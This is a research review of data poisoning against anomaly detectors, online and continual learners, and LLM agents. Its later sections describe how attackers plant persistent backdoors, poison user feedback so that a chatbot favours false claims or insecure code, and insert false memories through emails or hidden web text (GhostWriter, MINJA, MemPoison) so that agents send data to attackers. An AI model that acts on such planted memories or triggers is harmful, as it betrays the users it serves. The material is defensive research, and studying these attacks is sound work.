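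The attacker controls one sensor and can send false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. For example, if the sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector normally notices because the false level doesn't fit the other readings. To prepare the attack, the attacker first sends less extreme false readings, which the detector accepts and learns from.

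The researchers used two methods to choose these readings. Interpolation takes a step from the normal signal towards the planned attack and makes the step smaller whenever the detector raises an alarm. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training process to estimate how changing the poison would alter the final detector's error on the planned attack. In both cases the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. Poisoning counted as successful only if the retrained detector missed the attack and raised no alarms on normal data.

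Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks recorded at SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Poisoning could not hide any of them at full size. Four succeeded after they reduced the false readings, in one case from 1.213 times the sensor's normal range to 0.41. Adding two related sensors to the model then blocked three of the four. The fourth had needed no poison because the reduced attack was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold blocked it. They concluded that physical processes constrain the data so tightly that a detector cannot learn to accept a large anomaly without also misjudging normal readings. They suggested that the small size of their networks might also have helped.

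Two years later, an extended study largely reversed this result. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested seven attacks on water-level sensors at the same plant, and each succeeded in at least some settings. Most needed one to 40 poison samples, each a stretch of false readings.

| | 2020 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
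| Planned attacks | 10, as recorded at the plant | 7, recreated by altering normal training data |
| Signals in the model | Two, then up to four | Three or four |
| Length of the sequences the detector examined | 2 readings | 2 to 30 readings |
| Result | Four succeeded at reduced size, none after the defender's changes | All seven succeeded in at least some settings |

Extra sensors cannot explain the 2020 result, because both studies used the same four signals and alarm threshold for two of the attacks. The 2020 attacker failed at both attacks, while the 2022 attacker needed at most two poison samples when the detector examined short sequences.

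A more likely explanation is how the researchers built the attacks. The recordings contained only the falsified readings, so nobody knew what the sensors would have shown without the attack. In 2022 the researchers instead applied the same kinds of falsification to normal data, which gave the attacker unfalsified readings to start from. The size of the attacks also changed. Some recorded readings had gone far outside the normal range, with one sensor at 1.814 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. The recreated attacks shifted a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. In both studies' experiments with artificial signals, attacks that stayed within the familiar range were much easier to hide than those that went beyond it, which suggests that this change matters. The studies also differed in data scaling and training time, and neither isolated the cause.

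The detectors remained partly robust. With artificial signals, a large attack on a detector that examined sequences of 42 readings required 85 poison samples, about eight and a half times as much data as the training set. Kravchik and colleagues note that such long campaigns give operators more time to notice, and that normal drift in the signals may undo the poison before the attacker can use it. The attacker also needed to know the type of network. Poison that the researchers calculated for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 configurations they tried, although it did reduce that network's error on the attack.

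A plant that reacts to false readings makes the attack harder still. The 2022 study used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers adjust valves as soon as the readings change. These adjustments affected other sensors and could set off the detector or shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The attack therefore required two trained models, one to predict how the plant would respond to each poison sample and one to predict whether it would shut down. All four planned attacks then succeeded after 4 to 11 poison samples. The attacks had caused between 73 and 349 alerts without poisoning. After poisoning, three caused none, and the fourth caused 71, all just before the shutdown and too late to be useful.

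The same study tested some simple defences. Lowering the alarm threshold raised the number of poison samples needed and made some attacks impossible. In the water-plant data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder, but reduced the detector's F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms) from 0.846 to 0.824 at worst. Running two detectors side by side also helped. In one test on artificial signals, poisoning a detector with short sequences took 8 samples and one with longer sequences took 5, but poisoning both at once took 62. An attacker with enough time might still succeed, since the 62 samples did work.

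### When in the stream to strike

All these attackers followed a fixed rule, such as adding chaff when a link is busy or moving step by step towards a target. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) asked how much more damage an attacker could do by calculating which inputs to alter and when.

Their learner is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results, and chooses one of two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. After each example it updates its weights w:

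w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × [slope of the error on example t + λ × w(t)]

The learning rate η(t) sets the size of the step, and the term with λ keeps the weights from growing too large. The attacker may alter up to K of the T examples in the stream, keeping every feature within a permitted range. The attacker tries to maximise the classifier's error, either at the end of the stream or in total over the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri call these the semi-online and fully online settings.

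Poisoning an online learner is harder than poisoning a fixed data set because altering one example changes every later version of the classifier. The researchers used the chain rule from calculus to work out how an example changes the weights immediately after it, how those weights change the next ones, and so on to the end. Working backwards lets the attacker reuse most of the calculation across examples. They also found that maximising the error could leave the search stuck on a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so they reversed the labels in a separate set of examples and looked for changes that would make the classifier fit the reversed labels.

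That still leaves the choice of which examples to alter. In a stream of 400 there are more than 10^55 ways to choose 40, far too many to try, so Wang and Chaudhuri proposed three shortcuts:

- The incremental attack repeatedly alters the example that currently has the greatest effect on the attacker's goal.
- The interval attack tries blocks of K consecutive examples and keeps the block that does the most damage.
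- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a group of examples at the start, then others at regular intervals to keep the classifier from recovering.

The three attacks were tested on streams of 400 examples from four data sets: artificial points, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, and spam and legitimate email. Classifiers trained on clean data were more than 90% accurate. The best of the three attacks did more damage than flipping labels or using poison designed without regard to the order of the examples, by a wide margin on every data set except the artificial points. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final classifier, and teach-and-reinforce caused the most errors throughout the stream.

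The best time to attack depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream. In most of these tests the learning rate η was 0.005 and the regularization strength λ was 0.4, so each update shrank the existing weights by 0.2%. After 400 updates, this shrinkage leaves at most 45% of the first example's contribution, and corrections from later examples can reduce it further. When the rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, attacks concentrated on the beginning, because the first step is about 400 times as large as the last. Learners with a quickly falling rate were also the most vulnerable overall. A system that learns less over time will be slow to recover from poisoned early data, even though it may look stable.

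Damaging the final classifier also appeared easier than causing errors throughout the stream. This is a problem for a threat detector because an attacker can choose when to strike. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging many recent classifiers, so that no single version depends heavily on a few inputs, but they did not test the idea.

The attacker in these experiments knows the whole stream in advance, while the adaptive attacker described earlier sees only what the model has learned so far. The results therefore suggest what good timing can achieve at best, since a real attacker would have to predict future traffic. The experiments also measured overall accuracy rather than missed threats, and only one of the four data sets involved a threat.

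*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, a 2019 paper by the same researchers, examines four standard defences that filter out suspicious examples before a model learns from them. It gives conditions under which a powerful attacker could still poison the learner rapidly. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, how well the defences worked depended on how easy the original classification problem was. A filter that protects a detector when attacks look very different from normal traffic may therefore do little when the two look alike.

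*Attacks on Online Learners*, a 2023 analysis by Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, considered an attacker who alters labels, using a standard theoretical model in which a "student" learns to imitate a "teacher" that supplies the correct answers. The researchers proved that the accuracy of simple linear students drops abruptly once the attack's strength passes a critical value. Experiments with larger networks and real data supported the theory. Greedy attacks, which choose the best immediate change without planning ahead, were very effective, especially when the data arrived in small batches.

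A gradual attack can have a sudden effect. Suppose the teacher gives each input a score, positive for safe and negative for dangerous, and the attacker replaces it with a mixture in which a fraction a is the opposite of the correct score. A linear student that fits these mixtures ends up with (1 − 2a) times the teacher's weights. If a is 0.49, the student's scores are only 2% of their proper size, but they all have the correct sign, so it makes no mistakes. If a is 0.51, every answer is wrong. An operator who tracked only accuracy would get no warning, but one who tracked the size of the scores would see them shrink.

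### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In every experiment above, the researchers played the attacker. Evidence from real systems is much thinner. The strongest comes from the campaigns of false "not spam" reports against Gmail's spam filter, which show that spammers think poisoning is worth attempting on a large scale. But the campaigns don't show how much spam got through as a result, so they can't confirm the success rates from the laboratory.

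Nelson also collected real emails that resembled the dictionary and focused attacks. Some consisted largely of rare words, one repeated words that were more common, and none advertised anything. Training on the messages full of rare words would probably have taught a filter to treat those words as signs of spam. But the senders' intentions are unknown, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The most famous case outside security is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users provoked it into posting abuse. Tay shows how quickly strangers can exploit a system that responds to their input, but it was not designed to recognise threats.

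## Can poisoning make a continual learner forget what it knew?

An attacker can make a detector forget an attack it learned to recognise months ago without changing how it classifies current traffic. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training on new data adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that data alone, which can overwrite what the network learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen described this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

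Suppose a company's filter scores each message by adding w₁ if it has a login link and w₂ if it has an attachment containing a program. It flags any message that scores above 0.5. Training reduces the average squared difference between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for legitimate mail. In April the engineers train the filter on phishing, which uses login links, and w₁ ends up at 1. In July they train it on infected attachments.

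If no July message contains a login link, w₁ stays at 1. If a share p of the July messages are harmless and contain one, they add p × w₁² to the error, and lowering w₁ adds no error on any other July message. With enough training, w₁ falls to 0, however small p is. The filter then catches infected attachments but lets phishing through. Genuine login notices could cause this, and an attacker can cause it deliberately by sending harmless, correctly labelled messages that contain login links.

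### Two remedies and their weak points

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and others proposed in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, write the quantity that the learner minimises as

error on the new task + λ × sum over all weights of I × (w − w_old)²

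Here w_old is a weight's value after the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight's importance, I, is the square of the rate at which the old task's error changes with that weight.

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. iCaRL, a 2017 method by Rebuffi and others, stores real examples. Generative replay instead trains another network to produce imitations of the old data.

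In the mail filter, EWC leaves w₁ at w_old × c/(p + c), where c = λ × I. Replay leaves it at q/(p + q), where q is the share of the training data made up of stored phishing messages. When c and q are both 0.05, the two remedies protect the filter equally well in July. If 1% of the data is poison (p = 0.01), w₁ falls to 0.83 and the filter still catches phishing, but at 10% w₁ falls to 0.33 and phishing gets through.

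EWC ties each weight to its most recent value, so the effects of repeated attacks add up. If the attacker poisons 1% of the data in each of four successive tasks, w₁ falls to 0.83, 0.69, 0.58 and 0.48, and phishing gets through after the fourth task. Replay keeps w₁ at 0.83 throughout, because the stored messages still show what phishing looked like in April. But if the attacker can relabel those messages as legitimate, replay itself pushes w₁ to 0.

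### Attacks that cause forgetting

Umer and colleagues attacked a small network that used EWC to learn five tasks, each requiring it to tell two handwritten digits apart. They added a small grey square and a wrong label to 1% of the training images in one or more later tasks. Without an attack, the network classified 98% of images from the first task correctly. After the poisoning, accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers put the square on half of those images, even if they had poisoned only the last task. That implies about 54% accuracy on the marked images, where guessing would give 50%.

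The researchers called this targeted forgetting, but the network still classified at least 96% of the unmarked images correctly. It had kept the old ability and learned a backdoor that overrode it on marked images. Testing an attack detector with such a backdoor on old attacks would not reveal the problem unless some of them contained the trigger.

Later attacks removed the ability itself. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) significantly reduced accuracy on the chosen task for three continual-learning methods, without changing any labels. A follow-up, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), compared this approach with a cruder one that inserts mislabelled examples of an old task into the data for later tasks. When 1% of the data in the last two of five tasks were such examples, the accuracy of a network with generative replay fell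 from 87% to 23% on the first pair of digits.

Mislabelled images of old digits are easy to spot among new ones. The subtler attack slightly alters images from the new task and keeps their correct labels. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and the attacker searches for alterations that satisfy

push from an altered new image with its correct label ≈ push from an old image with a wrong label

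The disguise weakened the attack. With 1% poison, accuracy on the first pair fell only to 72%. In a separate test on rotated digits, a standard outlier filter caught up to 98% of the mislabelled images but no more than 8% of the disguised ones. Both attacks did less damage on small photographs of animals and vehicles, where 3% mislabelled data reduced accuracy on the first task only from 78% to 72%.

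These attackers needed examples from the old task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need them. The attacker searches for images that the model confidently assigns to its old classes, which gives a rough reconstruction of the old data. The attacker then adds noise to the new task's images, chosen so that training on the noisy images increases the model's errors on the reconstructions.

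The researchers split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and poisoned every image in the last task. Without an attack, a network using EWC lost an average of 5.2 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, compared with when it had learned them. The strongest attack raised this loss to 29.1 points, but random noise of the same size raised it to 12.2. The attack also cut accuracy on the new task from 68% to 26%, which an operator would probably notice. A stealthier version raised the loss on earlier tasks to 24.7 points and left accuracy on the new task at 42%.

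Increasing EWC's penalty reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the network worse overall. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* shows more generally that no choice of penalty guarantees that the model will converge on the right answer if an attacker can shift the data in a constant fraction of tasks.

Forgetting is hard to detect as well as to prevent. Han, Choi and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) that a learner that has discarded its old data cannot track its accuracy on old tasks. The mail filter's engineers would need to keep some of April's phishing messages for testing, even if they never trained the filter on them again.

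### Backdoors that survive later training

Continual learning can also erase what an attacker has taught. Umer and colleagues argued that EWC would preserve the false association, but all their attacks poisoned the final task, so they did not test whether it would survive later clean training. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five tasks, then trained the network normally on the other four. All three backdoors stopped working within two or three further tasks, as the network learned to rely on the object in the picture instead of the trigger.

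To make a backdoor last, the researchers placed it in the weights that later training changes least, which they found using EWC's measure of importance. In one test, later tasks changed the 200 most important neurons by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. Backdoors in the important neurons succeeded in about 90% of attempts across six continual-learning methods, including EWC and replay.

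The team also tested the backdoor on text, using ten tasks made up of posts from online discussion groups. Adding a baseball player's name to a post about ice hockey made the model classify it as baseball. The backdoor worked 93% of the time on average and still worked 85% of the time after the last task.

To carry out this attack, someone must control the training for one task or supply the code that trains the model; sending data to a detector is not enough. The risk therefore comes mainly from downloaded models and software. The experiments suggest that an attacker who can only send messages may need to renew an ordinary backdoor regularly.

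### When the attacker sees only the current task

Most of these attackers know the model, see several tasks or control the training. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, who supplies the data for one task, has no access to the model, and knows nothing about earlier or later tasks. A company that buys training data from several suppliers, one batch at a time, could face such an attacker. The learner stores no old examples and must classify each image among all the classes it has trained on, without information about which task the image belongs to.

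The attack requires no calculation. The attacker applies an ordinary image effect, such as blurring, and leaves the labels correct. In BASE, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In BAIT, the attacker blurs every image in half of the classes, and the network can then tell the classes apart by sharpness instead of by what the pictures show. The attack on Polygraph, which generated signatures for computer worms, relied on the same kind of irrelevant feature.

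The main experiments used networks with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the new model to keep giving the old model's answers. The table shows the final accuracy of three learners before and after a BAIT attack on the third of five tasks. The data were CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, with two classes per task.

| Learner | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | Overall |
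|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all classes at once | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| LwF, no stored examples | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
| Ordinary training with 2,000 stored clean examples | 73.9% → 73.8% | 74.8% → about 35% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 79.1% → 71.3% |

The attack harmed only the poisoned task when the network trained on all the classes together or stored clean examples of old classes. When it learned one task at a time without stored examples, the attack also damaged tasks the network had learned earlier and tasks it had not yet learned. Among the learners that stored no examples, LwF lost the most overall accuracy, 14.5 points. EWC's accuracy fell from 18.2% to 14.8%, but it was already low, since guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

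This attacker needs a much larger share of the task's data than the earlier attackers. Blurring all the images in half of the classes worked well on CIFAR-100, but blurring 80% of those images did much less damage. A stranger who contributes 1% of a company's mail could not mount this attack, but someone who supplies a whole batch could.

With LwF, raising the penalty against change from 1 to 10 increased the damage to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points, because a learner that normally remembers more also has more to forget. The stronger penalty reduced the damage to later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points.

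### Detecting the poisoned task and undoing the damage

Engineers usually test a newly trained model on held-out data from the new task. In this attack the held-out images are poisoned too, so the model appears to perform reasonably well. Pawlak and colleagues proposed a check that needs no clean test images from the new task. The system saves a copy of the model before training, then runs the new task's data through the old and new versions. It measures how much the average activity in each layer has changed and keeps a running total from one layer to the next. This total rises faster after poisoned training than after clean training.

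To set the alarm threshold, the defender trains several times on an early task they assume is clean, using different random starting points, and records how fast the total rises each time. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of these values, the check caught 85% of BASE attacks and 70% of BAIT attacks, with false alarms on 2.2% of clean tasks. At these rates, if 80 of 1,000 tasks contained a BAIT attack, the check would catch 56 attacks, miss 24 and raise about 20 false alarms.

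Those rates are uncertain. The paper describes a test set in which 8% of tasks were poisoned, but its percentages fit 20 poisoned tasks and 45 clean ones, so the 2.2% false-alarm rate would represent one task. This threshold was also the best of five the researchers compared on the same tests, so a defender who had to choose one in advance might do worse. The attackers did not try to evade the check.

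If the alarm is triggered, the system restores the saved model and skips the task. Pawlak and colleagues did not measure accuracy after this step. Restoring the old weights would undo all the damage from that task if the check caught it before training moved on. But the mail filter would then learn nothing about infected attachments. An attacker who wants that outcome could poison the July data obviously enough to trigger the alarm.

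Keeping old examples looks like a better defence, as long as they stay clean. Pawlak and colleagues consider it unrealistic to guarantee this, because an attacker who can poison several tasks can get poisoned examples into storage. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* (2025) describes a direct attack on the stored set, using images that overlap with neither the model's training data nor its test data.

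Generative replay has a different weakness, which Pawlak and colleagues describe in their review of earlier attacks. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to some images and gives them wrong labels. The network learns to link the pattern with those labels, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly. But the generator fails to reproduce the pattern, so the images it later replays look ordinary and still have the wrong labels. Training on these images makes the network begin to forget.

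### From pictures to threats

Most of these experiments measured how well a network classified pictures. They show that poisoning one task can damage another when both depend on the same weights, which should hold for any neural network trained the same way. They don't show how many attacks a threat detector would miss, because they measured overall accuracy, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

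The experiments also present each class once and never again, whereas real phishing usually keeps arriving while engineers train a filter on something else. If those messages get correct labels, they work like replay and help the filter keep its ability to recognize phishing. An attacker might therefore stop sending phishing for a few months, wait for the filter to forget it, and then resume.

Researchers have begun to test attacks on the stored examples using security data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) studies a network intrusion detector that stores between 1% and 10% of each class's traffic records for replay. The attacker, who can change the stored records but not the model, gives every record a randomly chosen wrong label. Because the detector retrains on these records at every update, one break-in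 can affect all its later training. This is a severe test, since few attackers could relabel everything, and it does not show how much damage a few wrong labels would do.

Language models can lose their safety training in a similar way. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which requires recognising them. Companies then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when users don't intend it to. This can happen without an attacker, just as honest login notices could make the mail filter forget phishing.

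The remedies are similar too. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* evaluates replay on public models, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) adds a small number of safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Examples of refusals were especially useful, as was covering a wide range of harmful topics. These studies address forgetting during fine-tuning, and their defences could still fail against an attacker who chooses data to defeat them. Replaying refusals might also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, the equivalent of more false alarms.

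## How are AI agents poisoned through feedback and memory?

An AI agent built on a language model can change with use in two ways. Its developer can update the model's weights by training on records of how people used it, and the agent can write notes to consult later. An attacker can influence the weights through ratings and other feedback, and the notes through almost anything the agent reads.

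### What deployed agents learn from use

As of late 2026, still few agents learn continuously from their users. *Agent Gym* (2026), which proposes a way to correct agents after release, describes the behaviour of agents in business use as frozen at deployment, even though the rules they must follow keep changing.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception. It uses online learning in small batches, with training signals from its users. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 the company said it trains this model on which suggestions people accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day, an approach it called unusual. By March 2026 it was also training Composer, its coding agent, on live user interactions, with a new version every five hours.

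GitHub updates the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions more slowly. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and puts each through offline tests and a trial by GitHub and Microsoft engineers. The most promising then serve a small share of real requests. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of general chatbots also collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically retrain on them. A slower cycle gives engineers more time to catch a poisoned update, provided their tests cover whatever the attacker changed.

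Other products learn by saving notes to memory. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all have built-in memory (Bhardwaj, 2026, *SuperLocalMemory*). Some memories are shared by a whole team. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves everyone in a channel on the workplace chat service Slack and builds up shared context. One member's message, or one hijacked account, can influence the answers that everyone else gets.

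Poisoned feedback can also corrupt an agent's memory. A method called SkillOpt uses scored attempts at tasks to edit a file of instructions, while the model that reads the file stays frozen. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines how poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor in such a file. An agent can therefore learn something harmful even when its weights are frozen.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

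When a user upvotes an answer, the developer can store the question, the answer and the vote as one training example. Hillel and colleagues mainly used a training method called KTO, which works directly on such votes. It measures how much more likely the updated model is to give an answer than the original model was:

r = ln(probability under the updated model / probability under the original model)

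Training then reduces the average of

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, β sets how strongly votes count, and z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, r and z are both 0, so every example contributes 0.5. If β is 1 and an update doubles the probability of an upvoted answer while z stays near 0, that example's contribution falls to 0.33. Doubling the probability of a downvoted answer raises its contribution to 0.67. Training lowers these contributions, so it makes upvoted answers more likely, whether or not they are true.

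An ordinary user can choose the question and vote on the answer but cannot write the answer. Hillel and colleagues got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one when it appeared. Without the random choice, the model might never produce the false statement, and the attacker would have nothing to upvote. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, and the two smaller models that the researchers later trained did so 47% and 68% of the time.

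### How a few hundred votes can change a model for everyone

The main experiments retrained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them poisoned. The researchers simulated the logs of one malicious user and mixed them with a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then tested the retrained model without the attacker's random-choice instruction.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned choices in multiple-choice tests | Poisoned content in open-ended answers |
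|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The attack was much better at making the model prefer something it could already do, such as writing insecure code, than at teaching it a new fact that it would bring up on its own. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers were poisoned. With DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the effect was about 11% in multiple-choice tests, measured against the original model, and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the DPO figures are far lower.

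Honest feedback did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. In the centroid detector, by contrast, an attacker who supplies 1% of the inputs can move the average by only about 0.01 radii, because honest inputs pull it back. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes on unrelated questions don't oppose the poisoned ones, so the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If this holds for larger systems, even a large volume of honest feedback offers little protection on topics that few honest users rate. A developer could protect these topics better by limiting the votes from each account, at least until the attacker obtains more accounts.

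The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed after the attack, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed it. However, the researchers trained small open models on constructed logs, and commercial developers may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test.

These experiments measured wrong outputs. The insecure code result comes closest to showing that a model no longer recognizes danger, but nobody asked the model whether the code was safe. A mail assistant might be affected in the same way if an attacker kept upvoting its verdict that a certain kind of phishing is harmless, but the experiments did not test this.

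*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* describes earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who showed that poisoned preference labels can plant a "universal jailbreak backdoor", which makes a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger is present. This work is closer to the question of threat recognition because the triggered model fails to treat a harmful request as a threat. But the attacker supplied the labels used in training, which is more access than a user with a vote button has.

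### One false memory, from inbox to action

Memory gives an attacker a more direct route, because a false entry can take effect without any training. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, describes the process with two operations. Before session t, the agent retrieves context from its memory M for the user's request x:

context(t) = retrieve(M(t − 1), x(t))

After the session it updates the memory from the full record of what happened, including anything its tools returned:

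M(t) = update(M(t − 1), record(t))

When the agent reads a poisoned web page or email, the content becomes part of the record. It can then enter memory M and reach later sessions, even though the attacker never writes to M directly.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack on an office assistant that reads its user's email. The attacker sends a routine-looking message claiming that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant processes the message automatically and saves the claim, perhaps as a summary or a short fact. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send that colleague a document. The assistant searches its memory for entries close in meaning to the request, finds the false address, and sends the document to the attacker.

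The user's request was innocent, and the attacker did nothing on the day of the theft. The attack took effect long after the agent had read the malicious text, unlike an ordinary prompt injection. Torres and colleagues, who call their attack GhostWriter, tested it on five agent designs with four language models. About 98% of the poisoned messages got into memory, and about 60% later took effect.

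The malicious text can be invisible to people. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official emergency booking service, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

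In both examples the agent does the wrong thing because it believes something false. It may still recognise phishing emails as well as before. The GhostWriter rates measure how often entries got into memory and later changed the agent's behaviour, so they don't show whether its general ability to recognise threats declined.

### From database access to ordinary conversation

AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) is the early reference point. It assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker creates a backdoor by adding records designed so that the agent retrieves them when a chosen trigger appears in a request. Someone with that much access could often do damage more simply, so later researchers looked for attacks that require less access.

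MINJA, an attack by Dong and others, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share its memory. The attacker asks normal-looking questions and adds a plausible note that leads the agent to a wrong step, such as looking up one patient's records under another patient's number. The agent saves its reasoning as an example for later. The attacker shortens the note over a series of questions, until the stored examples contain the wrong step but not the wording that would reveal the attack. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these examples and copy the mistake. In the original experiments, over 95% of attempts placed a malicious example in memory, and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most data sets.

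Wang and colleagues noticed that both attacks depend on the memory storing text more or less as it arrives. Many newer systems use a language model to pick out important facts and rewrite them, which can discard the attacker's trigger, change its wording, or store it separately from the harmful content. Their own attack, MemPoison, is designed to survive this process. It joins the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement, and it uses a trigger that resembles a proper name, because rewriting tends to leave names unchanged. They also choose the trigger so that texts containing it end up close together in the numerical space the agent searches, and far from ordinary text.

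The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a personal assistant that started with 2,000 legitimate memories. For attacks that use a trigger, only requests containing the trigger are counted.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text as it arrives | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

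LangMem and Mem0 select and rewrite facts, which almost eliminated the two older attacks, although neither system was designed as a defence. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attacks, because the researchers had to adapt AgentPoison to an attacker without database access. When they removed the connecting statement from MemPoison, its success on Mem0 also fell to zero.

MemPoison's high success rates depend on the trigger appearing in a later request. An attacker can hide the trigger in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or send the request themselves if the memory is shared. The success rates don't measure how often an attacker would manage this.

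### Waiting and slow drift

A poisoned entry that works at first might disappear as the agent updates its memory. Wang and colleagues tested this by running 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue after planting the poison. After 40 rounds, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time when the agent merged related memories, 95% when it updated old ones, and 90% when it forgot unimportant ones.

Routine merging damaged the legitimate memories more than the poisoned ones. The agent answered 93% of ordinary questions correctly after 10 rounds but only 81% after 40, because the summaries blurred or invented details.

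Attackers can also spread the harm over many interactions. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoors could evade tests that judged each step separately, until their effects appeared in later interactions. This resembles the boiling-frog attack on the Abilene network. The simulations show that a test has to follow an agent over time, but they don't measure how often such attacks occur in practice.

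*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack called EvoBreak, in which the agent completes several tasks and saves an experience from each. The experiences are harmful only in combination, so a filter that inspects one entry at a time has nothing to reject.

### How realistic are the success rates?

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) challenge MINJA's figures most directly. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, they argue that the original tests used idealised conditions, with little in the agent's memory before the attack. They ran a MINJA-style attack on an agent that looks up health records, trying 50 wordings of a note that redirects one patient's number to another's.

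When the agent started with an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the model GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1. The researchers then gave the agent six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, and the success rates fell to about 6% and 0%. The agent retrieved only the three entries most similar in wording to each request, and legitimate entries usually matched GPT-4o-mini's request more closely than the poisoned ones did.

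Retrieving more entries helped the attacker, with success rising to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama when the agent retrieved ten. In the GPT-4o-mini test, those ten were probably the entire memory, since the researchers had stored six legitimate entries and four poisoned ones. The legitimate entries therefore reduced the attack's success even when the model read them alongside the poisoned ones.

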